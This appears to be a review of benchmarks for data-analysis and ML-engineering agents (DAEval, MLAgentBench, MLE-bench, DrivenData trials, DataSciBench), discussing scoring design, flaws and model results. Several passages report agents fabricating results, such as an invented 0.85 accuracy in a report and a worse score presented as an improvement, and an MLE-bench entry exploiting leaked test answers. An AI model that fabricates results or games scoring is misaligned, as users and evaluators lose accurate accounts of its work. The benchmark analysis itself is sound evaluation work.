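Some constraints fix nearly the whole method. In one DAEval question, the agent must predict which Titanic passengers survived. The question specifies the model (linear regression), the seven columns to use, how to turn text into numbers, the share of passengers to hold back for testing, and the random seed, which determines who is in the test group. The expected accuracy is 0.78. An analyst would normally make these choices, and would probably not use linear regression, which predicts quantities rather than yes-or-no outcomes.

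Constraints can also be wrong. The prompt that taught GPT-4 to write them includes a sample question about whether a song's danceability and energy are related. The agent computes their correlation and a p-value, the probability of seeing a correlation at least that strong if the two were unrelated. If the p-value is below 0.05, the agent must answer "linear" when the correlation is at least 0.5 in either direction and "nonlinear" when it is weaker.

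The second rule is bad statistics. A weak correlation often means that the points lie loosely around a straight line, and in a file with 9,640 rows even a correlation of 0.1 has a p-value far below 0.05. An agent that correctly described the relationship as weak but linear would fail any question with this rule. Such questions test whether an agent follows instructions, which matters, but they penalize statistical judgement.

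Hu and colleagues had evidence that GPT-4's questions were at least as good as human ones. Experts wrote 54 questions about nine of the files, and other experts compared them with GPT-4's without knowing who wrote which. The reviewers found GPT-4's question harder in 60.66% of pairs. The largest gap in quality was in how clearly a question allowed only one answer. GPT-4's questions averaged 4.74 out of 5 on this measure and the human ones 4.14, which suggests that people leave some room for interpretation even when they write test questions.

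DAEval also has no questions that ask for charts. The analysts in the interviews considered charts essential, but Hu and colleagues saw no reliable way to grade them. Checking the code might miss faults in the chart itself, and models that could look at the chart were expensive and not accurate enough. They could have checked the columns and chart type, as Text2Analysis does, but that covers only part of what makes a chart good.

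Most of the questions are narrow, with 150 of the 257 involving only one concept, 97 involving two, and ten involving three or four. Hu and colleagues label 88 questions as hard, but only relative to the other questions in DAEval. GPT-4 repeatedly ranked questions in groups of five, and the team divided the resulting scale into three equal parts.

### How the labels may have filtered out hard questions

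The reference answers came from Advanced Data Analysis, OpenAI's data-analysis agent. Hu and colleagues sent it each question three times and kept an answer only if it was the same every time. This is a sensible way to catch occasional mistakes and ambiguous questions, since an agent that reads a question in different ways will give different answers.

But an agent also gives different answers when a question is too hard for it. Suppose the team starts with 100 easy questions, which the agent gets right 95% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it gets right half the time. The chance of three correct answers in a row is 0.95³, or about 86%, for an easy question and 0.5³, or 12.5%, for a hard one. About 86 easy questions and 12 or 13 hard ones would remain, so the share of hard questions would fall from half to about an eighth.

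The real numbers are unknown, and an agent can also repeat the same mistake three times. Three human experts later reviewed the questions and labels and found 93% of the labels correct. The team kept only the 85% of items that passed every check. The experts could only remove bad labels, not restore good questions that the agent had answered inconsistently.

So the surviving questions lean towards those that a 2023 agent could already answer reliably, though they still weren't trivial for the models of the time. GPT-4 got 203 questions right and 54 wrong, a score of 78.99%. GPT-3.5 scored 60.70%, and the best open model, Qwen-72B-Chat, scored 59.92%.

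### What training on agent runs changed

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to be a data-analysis agent. They had GPT-4 write questions about 631 other CSV files and solve them in their scaffold, and recorded every thought, program and output. They removed runs with invented results or unfinished solutions, then trained Code Llama, an open coding model, on the remaining 5,131 examples.

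The 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama with ordinary instruction training scored 31.13% on DAEval. The version trained on agent runs scored 64.59%, higher than GPT-3.5. Scores for the two smaller versions also roughly doubled, from 24.61% to 51.36% and from 26.67% to 55.86%.

The result suggests that DAEval measures more than the ability to write code. Code Llama could already write Python, and 5,131 examples are too few to teach a model much about programming. It probably learned to work in a loop of writing a little code, waiting for the real output, and using that output in the answer. GPT-4 had explicit instructions not to make up results, so every example showed this habit.

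Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test, though. GPT-4 wrote the training questions about files from GitHub, as it did for DAEval, and the agent used the same scaffold in training and testing. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to messier work.

Later groups got similar improvements with smaller models. Nie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 synthetic examples and raised its score on their corrected version of DAEval from 64.47% to 86.19%. In this case the improvement carried over to other tests. On the hard questions of DABstep, the payments benchmark, the model's score rose from 2.9% to 33.07%, although some of the training examples were based on DABstep questions.

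### DAEval scores in 2026

The most direct evidence that agents need to run code on DAEval comes from *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same models in two ways. In one, the model received the data files and had to answer without running any code. In the other, it could run Python in a loop. A language model graded both sets of answers.

| Model | DAEval score without code | DAEval score with Python |
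|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.58% | 89.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.30% | 86.77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.57% | 84.82% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.46% | 83.66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.46% | 80.93% |

No model can reliably average thousands of numbers by reading them, so a test that depends on real data should produce this gap. Nie and colleagues found further support when they withheld the files completely. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval but by only 40.5% on QRData, a set of statistics questions that also come with data files, so models could answer many of the QRData questions without looking at the data.

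But DAEval no longer separates strong models. On the corrected version, Nie and colleagues got 92.82% for Kimi K2, 92.26% for GPT-4o, 91.71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 89.50% for GPT-5.1. The percentages fit a set of 181 questions, so the best and worst of these models were six questions apart. With so few questions, chance alone can move a score of 90% by about four points in either direction. It is also a bad sign that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat GPT-5.1. On the hard DABstep questions, the same four models ranged from 7.41% to 37.04%.

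DAEval still separates small models from large ones, at least before special training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.56% on the corrected version. Small models catch up with training. Yang, Ning and colleagues (*EvoDS*, 2026) raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 67.3% to 91.1% by training it on successful runs and then rewarding it for solving tasks. They describe DAEval's tasks as "relatively simple".

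The scaffold now matters more than the choice between leading models. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o in seven scaffolds, and its DAEval score ranged from 71.6% to 92.4%. OpenAI's Code Interpreter scored highest, more than 14 points ahead of ReAct, a simple loop of thinking and acting. But a team that chose Code Interpreter for its DAEval score would have picked one of the worst scaffolds for longer work. On DA-Code, a set of 500 longer data-science tasks, it scored 17.1%, while ReAct scored 30.3%.

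Scaffolds probably also explain the lowest recent result, the 39% that Qwen3.6-35B scored when Picariello and colleagues had a single agent answer each question once. They used only the 246 questions with a usable label and required every answer to be a table in a prescribed form. Qwen3-8B, a smaller and older model, scored 80.54% in Jin and colleagues' tests. The 39% is therefore weak evidence about the model and isn't comparable with the other scores.

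The more useful finding is that adding a reviewer raised the score within the same scaffold. Picariello and colleagues used the same language model as the reviewer, with a different prompt. It read the agent's code and a preview of its result, without access to the label, and either approved the answer or sent it back with advice. With up to four retries, a single agent's score rose from 39.0% to 66.7%, using only about 10% more tokens (the units of text that determine the cost). Two agents with up to four retries scored highest, at 70.7%.

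The agent in the 39% runs could already fix code that crashed, so the extra points came from questions where the code ran but the result was wrong. This suggests that an agent's advantage over a one-shot program comes partly from seeing error messages and partly from checking whether results make sense. But the reviewer was unreliable. In a separate run with four agents, it approved a wrong answer in 53 of the 59 cases where all the answers were wrong.

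### What a correct answer leaves unchecked

DAEval checks only the final values, so it can't test whether an agent gives an analyst good reason to trust them. An agent may make an error and still happen to reach the right number, or it may report the right number and explain it badly.

Jin and colleagues tried to measure this separately by breaking answers into individual claims and having a language model judge what share of them the agent's recorded work supported. Across four benchmarks, including DAEval, the share for Claude Opus 4.5 was 73.57%. They then built an agent that must link every claim to a variable in its code or to earlier claims, so that a reader can trace a conclusion back to the data. This agent, based on Qwen3-8B, reached 87.61% and scored 85.99% on DAEval.

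An agent can document every step of its analysis and still get the wrong answer. When Jin and colleagues skipped the training stage that used complete runs, the agent learned to link its claims but not to solve whole problems. Its support rate rose to 95.01%, while its DAEval score fell to 26.46%.

How a benchmark grades answers can also affect how models learn, because developers use checkable answers as rewards in training. Jin and colleagues compared two reward schemes on the same partly trained model. One rewarded only the final outcome, and the other also rewarded code that ran and conclusions that followed from their premises. Rewarding only the outcome lowered the average score on the four benchmarks from 70.42 to 65.35 and the support rate from 85.29% to 76.46%. The second scheme raised them to 73.68 and 87.61%. The differences were small on DAEval alone, where the three versions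 scored between 84.05% and 85.99%.

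## The case for judging only the final result of an experiment

Prediction tasks don't need the constraints that DAEval puts on its questions. The benchmark's makers give the agent data, a goal and a metric, then score its predictions. They don't have to write a reference solution, and an agent that finds a better method than they had in mind gets a better score. Testini and colleagues point out that this lets an agent solve a task in ways a person might not.

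The score still has to be compared with something, because an error of 0.12 could be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. MLAgentBench compares the agent with a simple starting model, while MLE-bench compares it with the people who entered the same competition.

### MLAgentBench

Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, set 15 tasks in which an agent mostly has to build or improve a machine-learning model. Two of the tasks asked for research tools, such as a program that reviews literature, and had no numerical score. The version published at the ICML conference in 2024 has 13 tasks, the same number as the scored tasks of 2023:

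| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Well-studied datasets | Classifying small images (CIFAR-10), judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDb), sorting papers in a citation network by subject (ogbn-arxiv) |
| Introductory competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests | Predicting house prices, Spaceship Titanic |
| Kaggle competitions 2 to 10 months old in 2023 | Parkinson's disease progression, sea animals in photographs, essay scores, aircraft contrails in satellite images |
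| Open research problems | Imitating classic algorithms (CLRS), training a language model on about 10 million words (BabyLM) |
| Making code faster | A language model's text generation, an image model slowed by loops |

For each task, the agent gets a folder containing a description, the data (without the test answers) and usually starter code that trains a simple model and writes a correctly formatted submission file. The agent can read, write, copy and edit files, undo an edit, run any Python script and declare its final answer. It can also call a second language model to summarise a long file, edit a script or reflect on the notes so far. The software records every action and saves a copy of the folder after each one.

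The agent uses ReAct, a simple loop of thinking and acting. In the 2023 version, it also had to update a research plan and check which of its results it had confirmed. It could take up to 50 actions with Claude 1 and 30 with GPT-4, which cost more.

A run counts as a success if the final submission beats the starter code's average score by more than 10%. In one CIFAR-10 run, the starter model reached 52.53% accuracy after five passes through the training data. The agent raised the learning rate, which made the model much worse. It added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and got 49.34%. Then it enlarged the network, got 64.31%, saved that version's predictions and stopped. The gain was 11.8 percentage points, or 22% of the starter model's accuracy, so the run succeeds whether the 10% is measured in percentage points or relative to the starter score.

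The baseline is much lower on some tasks than on others. On four tasks, including house prices and IMDb, the starter code doesn't run by itself, so Huang and colleagues compare the agent with a trivial guess. For IMDb, that guess is 50% accurate, which almost any working text classifier will beat easily.

In *MLAgentBench*, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024) ran an agent with seven models. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average success rate, 37.5%. Success rates ranged from 100% on well-established older datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle challenges, some of which may have opened after the models' training data ended.

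Memorised solutions would produce this pattern. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, and many scripts online train good models on it. An agent that has seen enough of them can write a strong solution from memory with few experiments, but it can't do this for a contest that opened last month. Difficulty could also explain the pattern. The recent competitions are harder than CIFAR-10, and GPT-4 also scored 0% on BabyLM, for which researchers had not yet agreed on a good approach. With thirteen tasks, of which the newer ones are mostly harder, the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

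### What the final number leaves out

Huang and colleagues measured the success rate, but they also read the records of the CIFAR-10 runs and sorted them by what had happened. With Claude 1, the agent invented results in 20% of runs and got stuck fixing its own code in 40%. In one case it reported 26.35% accuracy as an improvement on a starter model, although its own notes put that model at 51.80%. GPT-4 mostly avoided both faults but failed because of bad plans, such as dropping columns of data before checking whether they were useful. The final score does not distinguish between these runs. Huang and colleagues found the records more helpful than a single score for improving an agent, but people had to read them because the language model the team considered for the job was unreliable.

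A success can hide problems too. In the CIFAR-10 run described above, the agent compared its versions by their accuracy on what its notes call the test set, then submitted predictions for the test set. If these were the same images, it chose its final version using the data it was scored on. With three versions to choose from, the advantage is tiny, but an agent that tried several hundred could gain a good deal from luck, and nobody could tell from the final score alone.

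### MLE-bench and its medals

For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) wanted harder tasks and a comparison with people. They started from 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, dropped the less carefully vetted community ones and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75, including one on how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade and one on finding ink in ancient scrolls. The team estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the competitions, not counting training time, and would need more than ten hours for 15.

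The agent has 24 hours per competition, on a machine with one mid-range graphics processor, and submits a single CSV file of predictions. It can ask a local server whether the file has a valid format, but the server gives no score. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so in those cases the team carved a new test set out of the public training data, usually a tenth of it. They then looked up where the agent's score would have placed on the original leaderboard and applied Kaggle's medal rules:

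| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10 + 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 + 0.2% |

In a contest with 2,000 teams, a team must place 200th or better to win bronze and 14th or better to win gold. In one with 50 teams, 20th place is enough for bronze. The main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. Only nine people have won more than 75 Kaggle medals, so a score near 100% would be an extraordinary result for a person.

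The best setup in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model in a scaffold called AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. More than half of those medals were gold, or about seven golds per full run, and Kaggle requires five golds for its Grandmaster title. Chan and colleagues caution that the agent had newer techniques than many of the original entrants, and that some of the 75 competitions never awarded medals.

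Giving o1-preview eight attempts at each competition instead of one raised its medal rate from 16.9% to 34.1%. The rate would have risen to about 77% if the agent had the same 16.9% chance in every competition, and would not have changed if it always won the same competitions and lost the rest. The actual result is closer to the second case, but luck still had a considerable effect on which medals a single run won.

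Scoring only the final result turned out to require some checks on whether the method was valid. Chan and colleagues forbid agents to type in predictions from memory, because a model may have seen the answers in training. An early version of GPT-4, for example, could recite rows of Kaggle's Titanic file. They use a language model to check the logs for rule-breaking and a plagiarism checker to reject code that is more than 60% similar to any of the competition's 50 top public notebooks.

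The MLE-bench paper also tested directly for the memorisation that the MLAgentBench results suggested. It measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition's pages, by how well the model could predict their wording, and found no link between familiarity and performance. It then rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to disguise where they came from, and GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of competitions, compared with 8.5% before. This is decent evidence that recognising a competition didn't inflate GPT-4o's score. It doesn't rule out help from general strategies that winners had published. GPT-4o also won few medals either way, and a stronger model might make better use of what it remembers.

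### Scaffold, time and the scores of 2026

GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, and 0.8% with the agent from MLAgentBench. AIDE, which was built for Kaggle, keeps a tree of complete solutions and prompts the model to repair or improve the promising ones until 24 hours pass or it has 500 versions. The other two agents often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. The MLAgentBench agent also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

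Extra hardware made little difference. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no graphics processor, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the team found no attempt to use the second in the logs it read. Extra time helped somewhat, with 100 hours per competition raising the medal rate to 11.8%. The number of medals sometimes fell during a run because AIDE replaced a medal-winning version with one that it wrongly judged to be better.

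Scores have risen enormously since then. The benchmark's code repository, *mle bench*, keeps a leaderboard, and the entries below, which run to February 2026, show how much of the rise came from scaffolds. (Its figure for o1-preview with AIDE is slightly higher than the paper's.)

| Scaffold | Model | Hours | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
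| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 52.0% |
| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |

A new version of one scaffold added 16 points with the same model. PiEvolve gained nine points with twelve more hours, and MLEvolve got the same result in half the time. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also reports large differences for the same model in different scaffolds, and gives them as a reason to train the models themselves instead of continuing to improve the software around them.

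The highest score on that leaderboard, 77.8%, is from Disarray, an entry that uses four models together. The leaderboard marks it as having used leaked test answers. The repository lists four competitions in which the data reveal the answers. In one, the task is to predict whether an online request for a free pizza will succeed, and a column in the data names the giver. The name is known only if somebody gave a pizza, so an agent that uses the column can predict every outcome. Its model would be useless for new requests but would still earn gold under outcome scoring. Four competitions out of 75 are worth about five percentage points, so if there are no other leaks, Disarray would still have led without them.

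Other faults in the list make medals easier or harder to win than they should be. One speech-recognition task has recordings of the same speakers in both the training and test sets, although the original contest kept the speakers separate. In three competitions the top scores and the median score are almost the same, so a tiny improvement or a lucky run can win a medal for an average entry. These three competitions belong to the "lite" set of 22 easy competitions that the makers suggest for anyone who can't afford the full benchmark. The pizza task and another faulty one are also in that set, so five of the 22 have known problems. The makers have put off repairs until a second version to avoid invalidating existing results.

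Later in 2026, Li, Murtadha and colleagues reported in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* that a system called Praxist won medals in 60 of the 75 competitions (80.0%). In each round, several agents try deliberately different experiments, and the findings that hold up pass to the next round. In the same team's tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, won 55 medals with the Opus 4.8 model. The two systems differed much more on gold medals and cost, which the medal rate doesn't measure. Praxist won 49 golds and Claude Code won 34. Praxist's model calls cost $3,054 in total, or about $41 per competition, and Claude Code's cost $38,370, or about $512.

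In November, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Pro² Agent* medal rates of 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. Their agent writes down a hypothesis about what is limiting its results, then tests it by making one change at a time. They call 76.0% the highest reported medal rate on the full benchmark, but Praxist's was higher. Their system also addresses a weakness of outcome scoring, which is that an agent may score its own work too generously. A separate service scores the agent's models on its validation data (the rows it sets aside to check them), so the agent never holds the answers.

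An ordinary coding agent now wins medals in nearly three-quarters of these competitions, so there is little room left to distinguish the best systems by their MLE-bench medal rate alone. The scores are strong evidence that agents can build good models for well-defined problems, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems, because every competition is public and old, and the memorisation tests covered only GPT-4o.

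### Coding agents in DrivenData's competitions

DrivenData, a company that runs data-science competitions, tried a simpler comparison with people. In *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, Clark describes how the company gave Claude Code (with Opus 4.5) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.2 Codex) the same prompt, the same computing environment and 24 hours. Each agent also got the documentation and simple benchmark solution that human entrants receive. When an agent stopped, the staff prompted it to go on, mostly by typing "Continue", but gave it no advice on data science.

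Clark reports the agent's place among the human entrants and its progress toward first place, on a scale where 0% is the benchmark solution's score and 100% is the winner's.

| Competition | Agent | Final place | Place of its best version | Final progress to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife photographs | Claude Code | 51 of 573 | 20 | 45% |
| | Codex | 20 of 573 | 11 | 62% |
| Flu vaccination, from survey-style tables | Claude Code | 251 of 2,277 | 251 | 93% |
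| | Codex | 297 of 2,277 | 297 | 92% |
| Children's recorded literacy exercises | Claude Code | 33 of 37 | 19 | −25% |
| | Codex | 19 of 37 | 12 | 46% |

Which agent looks impressive depends on whether the final result is reported as a rank or a score. Under Kaggle's rules, Claude Code's 51st place among the wildlife entrants would earn a bronze medal, one place short of silver, and Codex's 20th would earn silver. The other four final entries would earn no medal. But the vaccination entries got more than 90% of the way to the winning score, while the two wildlife entries that would win medals got 45% and 62% of the way. The vaccination scores are so close together that a small difference in score changes an entry's rank by many places.

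The gap between the agents' final and best places comes from poor validation. The agents made many versions, judged them on the training data and often submitted one that did worse on the real test than an earlier version had. In the wildlife competition, Claude Code planned five-way cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn to avoid being misled by one lucky split. But it never ran the cross-validation and relied on a single split. Clark suspects the agents were reluctant to start long jobs, since they seldom began a training run of more than 15 minutes. This mistake lowers the final place, but someone has to read the code to tell it apart from a bad choice of model.

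Clark found that agents also needed an ambitious target to keep working, and that an impossible target worked as well as a realistic one. When Codex worked on the literacy competition for nine days instead of one, its best place rose from 12th to 7th. Luck still mattered a lot, since one session could place in the top 2% and another in the top half.

A result may be weak evidence about the model itself. Gemini 3 Pro did so much worse in Google's own coding tool than the other two agents did that Clark left out its results. In scaffolds made for competitions, the same model earned the best scores on the February MLE-bench leaderboard among those that didn't involve leaked answers.

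Three competitions are too few for a general ranking, and both models have successors. But the results fit a pattern Clark describes from many trials, in which agents reach a good solution within hours and then stop improving before they match the winners.

### What the organisers have already done

*FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, calls most tasks in the older MLAgentBench unrealistic because they fit in a single script. It also argues that MLE-bench, another older benchmark, may reward data pipelines and correctly formatted files more than an understanding of machine learning. This second criticism was somewhat persuasive in 2024, when GPT-4o with AIDE produced a valid submission in only 54.9% of attempts, but it is less so now that agents almost always produce one.

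A more lasting objection is that competitions leave out the work done before they open. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks come with clean, documented data and a clear metric, whereas in real research, working out the data and the metric is part of the problem. Clark, an organiser, makes the same point, noting that DrivenData and its partners had chosen the problems, gathered the data and written the documentation before any agent started.

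## The case for scoring every subtask

A competition gives an agent one goal and one number to improve, but an office request often asks for several things at once, such as a clean table, some statistics and a chart that uses both. Zhang and colleagues made DataSciBench because they thought earlier benchmarks had mostly avoided such requests. In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, they wrote that existing tests, including MLAgentBench and Text2Analysis, focus on narrow tasks with easily obtained ground truth and simple metrics such as accuracy. In the 2026 version, published in the Findings of the computational linguistics conference ACL, they repeated the criticism and wrote that the prompts in Text2Analysis and DAEval "often only involve one task".

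Their remedy is to divide each request into parts and grade every part. An agent that cleans the data correctly but then builds a bad model gets some credit, and its developer can see which part went wrong.

### From a request to a set of tests

DataSciBench has 222 prompts. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 167 from BigCodeBench, a set of short Python tasks. The other 55 come from users of CodeGeeX (the coding assistant that also supplied NaturalCodeBench), from experts, and from a language model that imitated the experts' prompts. The team kept requests with keywords such as "machine learning" and dropped those that only asked for a code fix or an explanation of a basic concept. Experts then put every prompt in a standard format with an input, an instruction and a required output.

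One of the original requests describes a file with the region, height, weight, age and salary of 36 people, with some values missing. The final version adds little except file names and still tells the agent to fill in the missing weights "reasonably" from height and region. Keeping this request is a difference from the earlier benchmarks, since NaturalCodeBench's filter would have rejected it for having no single right answer.

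The experts changed other requests more. They turned one paragraph asking for an analysis of the Global Terrorism Database into six numbered steps (load, clean, summarise, plot, find patterns, group similar incidents), each with a named output file. This makes each step checkable, but it also gives the agent the plan, which an agent in MLAgentBench has to work out for itself.

The prompts cover six types of task: cleaning, exploration and statistics, visualization, predictive modeling, pattern finding, and report writing. The tests for a prompt are triples, each made up of a task type, one of 25 evaluation functions, and the code that runs the function. The team calls these Intention-Function-Code triples. In the 2025 version they were called Task-Function-Code triples, but they have otherwise changed little. There are 519 triples, or about 2.3 per prompt.

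One prompt supplies a chemical analysis of Italian wines in 14 columns and asks for a stacked bar chart and a file of processed data. Its published triple is:

- **Intention:** data cleaning and preprocessing.
- **Function:** data completeness.
- **Code:** compute the share of cells that are filled in the reference file and in the agent's `processed_data.csv`, and return true if the two shares are equal.

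Suppose the reference file has 100 rows, 14 columns and no gaps, so its share of filled cells is 1,400/1,400, or 1. An agent that leaves seven cells empty gets 1,393/1,400, or 0.995, and fails. But an agent that saves a single row of invented numbers gets 14/14 and passes. The triple checks only whether cells are filled, so it is useful only if other triples check the file's other properties.

Another published triple concerns a model that relates marketing spending to units sold. Its code calculates R-squared, the share of the variation in sales that the model explains, and passes the agent if the value is at least as high as the reference model's. This design is better because any model that predicts well enough can pass. However, the code mistakenly uses only the first number in the agent's parameter file, which it multiplies by spending. A straight line needs both a slope and an intercept,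 so one of them goes unchecked.

### Reference answers and pass marks

GPT-4o-mini wrote several programs for each prompt as a starting point for the reference answers. For the BigCodeBench prompts, the team ran the existing tests, and people rechecked the answers that passed. For the other 55, the team used self-consistency, preferring the answer that repeated attempts agreed on. Six authors then checked the triples and the outputs, and three of them discussed doubtful cases.

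The authors' checks matter a lot here because GPT-4o-mini helped choose the evaluation functions and write their code. When the team later tested the model on the 55 prompts, it passed every triple in only 12.73% of its runs. Machine-made answer keys are a problem in other benchmarks too, but few depend so much on one model.

Many of the functions return a number, which a rule turns into pass or fail:

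| Function | What it measures | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | How well separated the groups are, from −1 to 1 | Threshold of 0.5 |
| Model accuracy | Share of correct predictions, or a related score called F1 | Threshold of 0.9 |
| R-squared | Share of variation that the model explains | Threshold of 0.9 |
| Data accuracy | Mean squared error against the reference | Threshold of 0.05 |
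| Data cleaning completeness | Number of rows or columns left after cleaning | Same number as the reference |

Fixed thresholds are easy to apply, but the same threshold can be impossible to meet on one dataset and trivial on another. If customers' habits overlap, even the best grouping may fall short of a silhouette score of 0.5. If 95% of transactions are honest, a model that labels every transaction honest is 95% accurate. Zhang and colleagues list a comparison with the reference answer beside most of these thresholds but don't explain how the two combine.

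The last rule in the table is a problem for open requests. The terrorism request includes a cleaning step to handle missing values, remove duplicates and correct anomalies, but doesn't specify how. If the reference solution fills the gaps and an agent deletes incomplete rows, the two files have different numbers of rows. The function would then fail the agent, although a careful analyst could defend either choice.

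For charts, GPT-4o-mini compares the agent's chart with the reference chart and gives one point each for matching data, axes, graphical elements, annotations and layout. In one published example, a bar chart loses a point because it prints the dollar amount on each bar and the reference chart doesn't, though many readers would prefer the chart with the amounts. The judge's ratings agreed well with human ratings, with an overall correlation of 0.85, but that comparison used qualities such as clarity and factual accuracy rather than the five criteria in the judge's instructions.

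### Completion rate and success rate

The completion rate gives partial credit. A step earns 0 points if it is missing or fails, 1 if it succeeds without complying fully, and 2 if it succeeds and complies. With T steps that earn s₁ to s_T points,

completion rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / (2 × T)

The success rate counts only runs in which every triple passes. Zhang and colleagues calculate it with the pass@k formula, using n = 10 runs per prompt and k = 1, which gives the share of a prompt's ten runs that pass. For BigCodeBench prompts, a run passes if its function's outputs match the reference.

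The two rates can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each make ten attempts at the earlier request for a clean Titanic table, a correlation and a chart. Agent A gets everything right in five runs and crashes before saving anything in the other five. Agent B always gets the table and the correlation right but never saves the chart.

| | Points earned, out of 60 | Completion rate | Fully passing runs | Success rate |
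|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 × 6 = 30 | 50% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Agent B | 10 × 4 = 40 | 66.7% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

An analyst who can draw the chart in a minute would probably prefer Agent B. A company that feeds all three files into another program would prefer Agent A, which works half the time. This difference in needs is a good reason to report both rates.

Partial credit can reward steps that only appear to work. In a sample run from Zhang and colleagues' code repository, the agent is asked to fine-tune a model that detects the mood of tweets, test it and write a report. Its code for the first step only loads a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. In the second step, it can't find the test data, and the program prints "File not found". In the third, it writes a PDF with an accuracy of 0.85 that it made up as sample data. The scaffold marks all three steps as successful because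 the code ran. The benchmark's own checks come later, so this run wouldn't necessarily score well. But an older scoring function in the repository could give up to half of the full completion rate without comparing outputs with the reference answers.

### Results for 26 models

The 2026 paper covers eight models that companies offer as online services, eight open general models, nine open coding models and DeepAnalyze-8B, which its developers trained to do whole analyses. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so the results say little about the best current models. The overall score combines the two rates with the chart judge's score and the results of five of the evaluation functions:

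overall score = 0.65 × completion rate + 0.05 × success rate + 0.05 × chart score + 0.05 × (sum of the five function scores)

Zhang and colleagues give the completion rate most of the weight because they think the other measures mean little if an agent doesn't complete the core steps. But the formula is flawed because it mixes two scales. The chart score runs from 0 to 5 and the other scores from 0 to 100, and the published totals can be reproduced only by leaving the chart score unconverted. Perfect charts therefore add only a quarter of a point, and a perfect agent would score 95.25 instead of 100.

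The table shows nine of the 26 models, with success rates split by the source of the prompts where the paper gives them:

| Model | Success, 167 BigCodeBench prompts | Success, 55 other prompts | Success, all prompts | Completion, all prompts | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.62% | 19.82% | 66.31% | 68.44% | 64.51 |
| DeepAnalyze-8B | not given | not given | 59.91% | 66.24% | 61.11 |
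| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 70.12% | 12.55% | 55.86% | 61.23% | 56.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63.35% | 17.27% | 51.93% | 58.87% | 54.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.11% | 12.73% | 50.63% | 57.78% | 54.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.48% | 8.00% | 47.48% | 58.11% | 52.29 |
| GLM-4.6 | 81.44% | 20.00% | 66.22% | 44.46% | 45.94 |
| o1-mini | 35.15% | 13.45% | 29.77% | 45.26% | 38.78 |
| GLM-4.5-Flash | 71.86% | 16.36% | 58.11% | 36.79% | 37.40 |

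GLM-4.6 succeeds almost exactly as often as GPT-4o but scores 18.6 points lower overall. Its completion rate is 24 points lower, which at a weight of 0.65 accounts for 15.6 points of the gap. The five function scores account for another 2.8 points, and the chart score accounts for 0.15.

It is harder to see why a model that finishes as many requests as GPT-4o would complete so many fewer steps, and Zhang and colleagues don't discuss it. On the BigCodeBench prompts, the two rates use different checks, so a model might return the right result without every step that the triples expect. But the same triples decide both rates on the other 55 prompts, where GLM-4.6 has a success rate of 20.00% and a completion rate of 9.12%. A run that passes every triple should earn full points, so the completion rate should be at least as high as the success rate. Even if every passing step earned only one of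 two points, the completion rate would be at least 10%. Either prompts with many steps count for more than the formula suggests, or there is a mistake in the calculation. GPT-4o's completion rate on these prompts is also lower than its success rate, but by less (17.89% against 19.82%).

The team also seems to have run the newer models fewer times per prompt. GLM-4.6's success rate is exactly 147 out of 222 prompts, and GLM-4.5-Flash's is exactly 129 out of 222, which suggests one run per prompt. GPT-4o's rate fits 1,472 passing runs out of 2,220, or ten runs per prompt.

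GLM-4.6's ninth place, just below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, is therefore weak evidence about the model. Zhang and colleagues tried three other sets of weights and found rank correlations of at least 0.97 with their own ranking, so the order of most models doesn't depend much on the weights. But GLM-4.6 rises from ninth to fourth under one of these alternatives, which gives the success rate half the weight.

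DeepPavlov, an outside team, has published a modified copy of Zhang and colleagues' code that fixes several bugs, including errors in the metric calculations. These fixes may or may not affect the GLM-4.6 figures. The copy also cuts the number of runs from ten to three and allows at most five attempts at a subtask, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

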